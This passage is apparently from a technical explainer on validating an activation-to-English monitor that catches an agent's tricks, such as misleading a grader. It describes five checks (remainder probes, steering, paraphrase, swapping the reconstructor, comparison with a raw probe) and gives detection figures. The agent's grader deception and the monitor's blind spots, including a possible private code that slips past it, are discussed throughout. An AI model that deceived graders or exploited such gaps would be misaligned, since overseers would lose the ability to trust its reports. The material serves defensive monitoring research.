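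1. **Measure the remainder.** The developer subtracts each reconstruction from the real activation, then trains separate probes for the trick on the activation, the reconstruction and what is left over. On new tricks, they score 0.98, 0.85 and 0.93. The reconstruction has lost evidence that the activation contained, and the remainder still holds a good deal of it. The reconstructor may be at fault instead of the text, but until someone finds out, a description that mentions no trick is weak reassurance.

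2. **Intervene.** In the descriptions, the developer changes "mislead the grader" to "report honestly" and steers the agent with the difference between the two reconstructions. False statements fall from 60% of runs to 25%. An equally large edit to an unrelated claim reduces them only to 55%, so the effect depends on what the edit says. Since steering may add a new idea instead of changing an old one, the developer also tells the agent that nobody will grade the work. If the original description was right, false statements should become rarer then too.

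3. **Paraphrase.** An outside model rewords the descriptions of the familiar tricks, and the number of alarms falls from 88 to 85. The monitor hardly depends on particular wording, though the three lost cases deserve a look. This check would still miss a private code that uses false claims.

4. **Swap the reader.** The developer trains a new reconstructor on the same model's activations, using descriptions that the original pair did not write. If it reconstructs much less from the monitor's descriptions than the original does, the pair may share a code. The developer also gives the descriptions to a different judge model and to a few people, who should raise mostly the same alarms.

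5. **Compare with a raw probe.** The developer trains a probe on the familiar tricks and sets both monitors to raise false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts.

| Monitor | Familiar tricks caught | New tricks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| English descriptions | 88 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alarm from either | 97 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Given these results, the raw probe should be the main alarm, and the descriptions can help people investigate what it flags. Using both as alarms would catch three more of the new tricks, but it could nearly double the false alarms. People would then have to read up to 1,000 more transcripts for every 100,000 honest ones.
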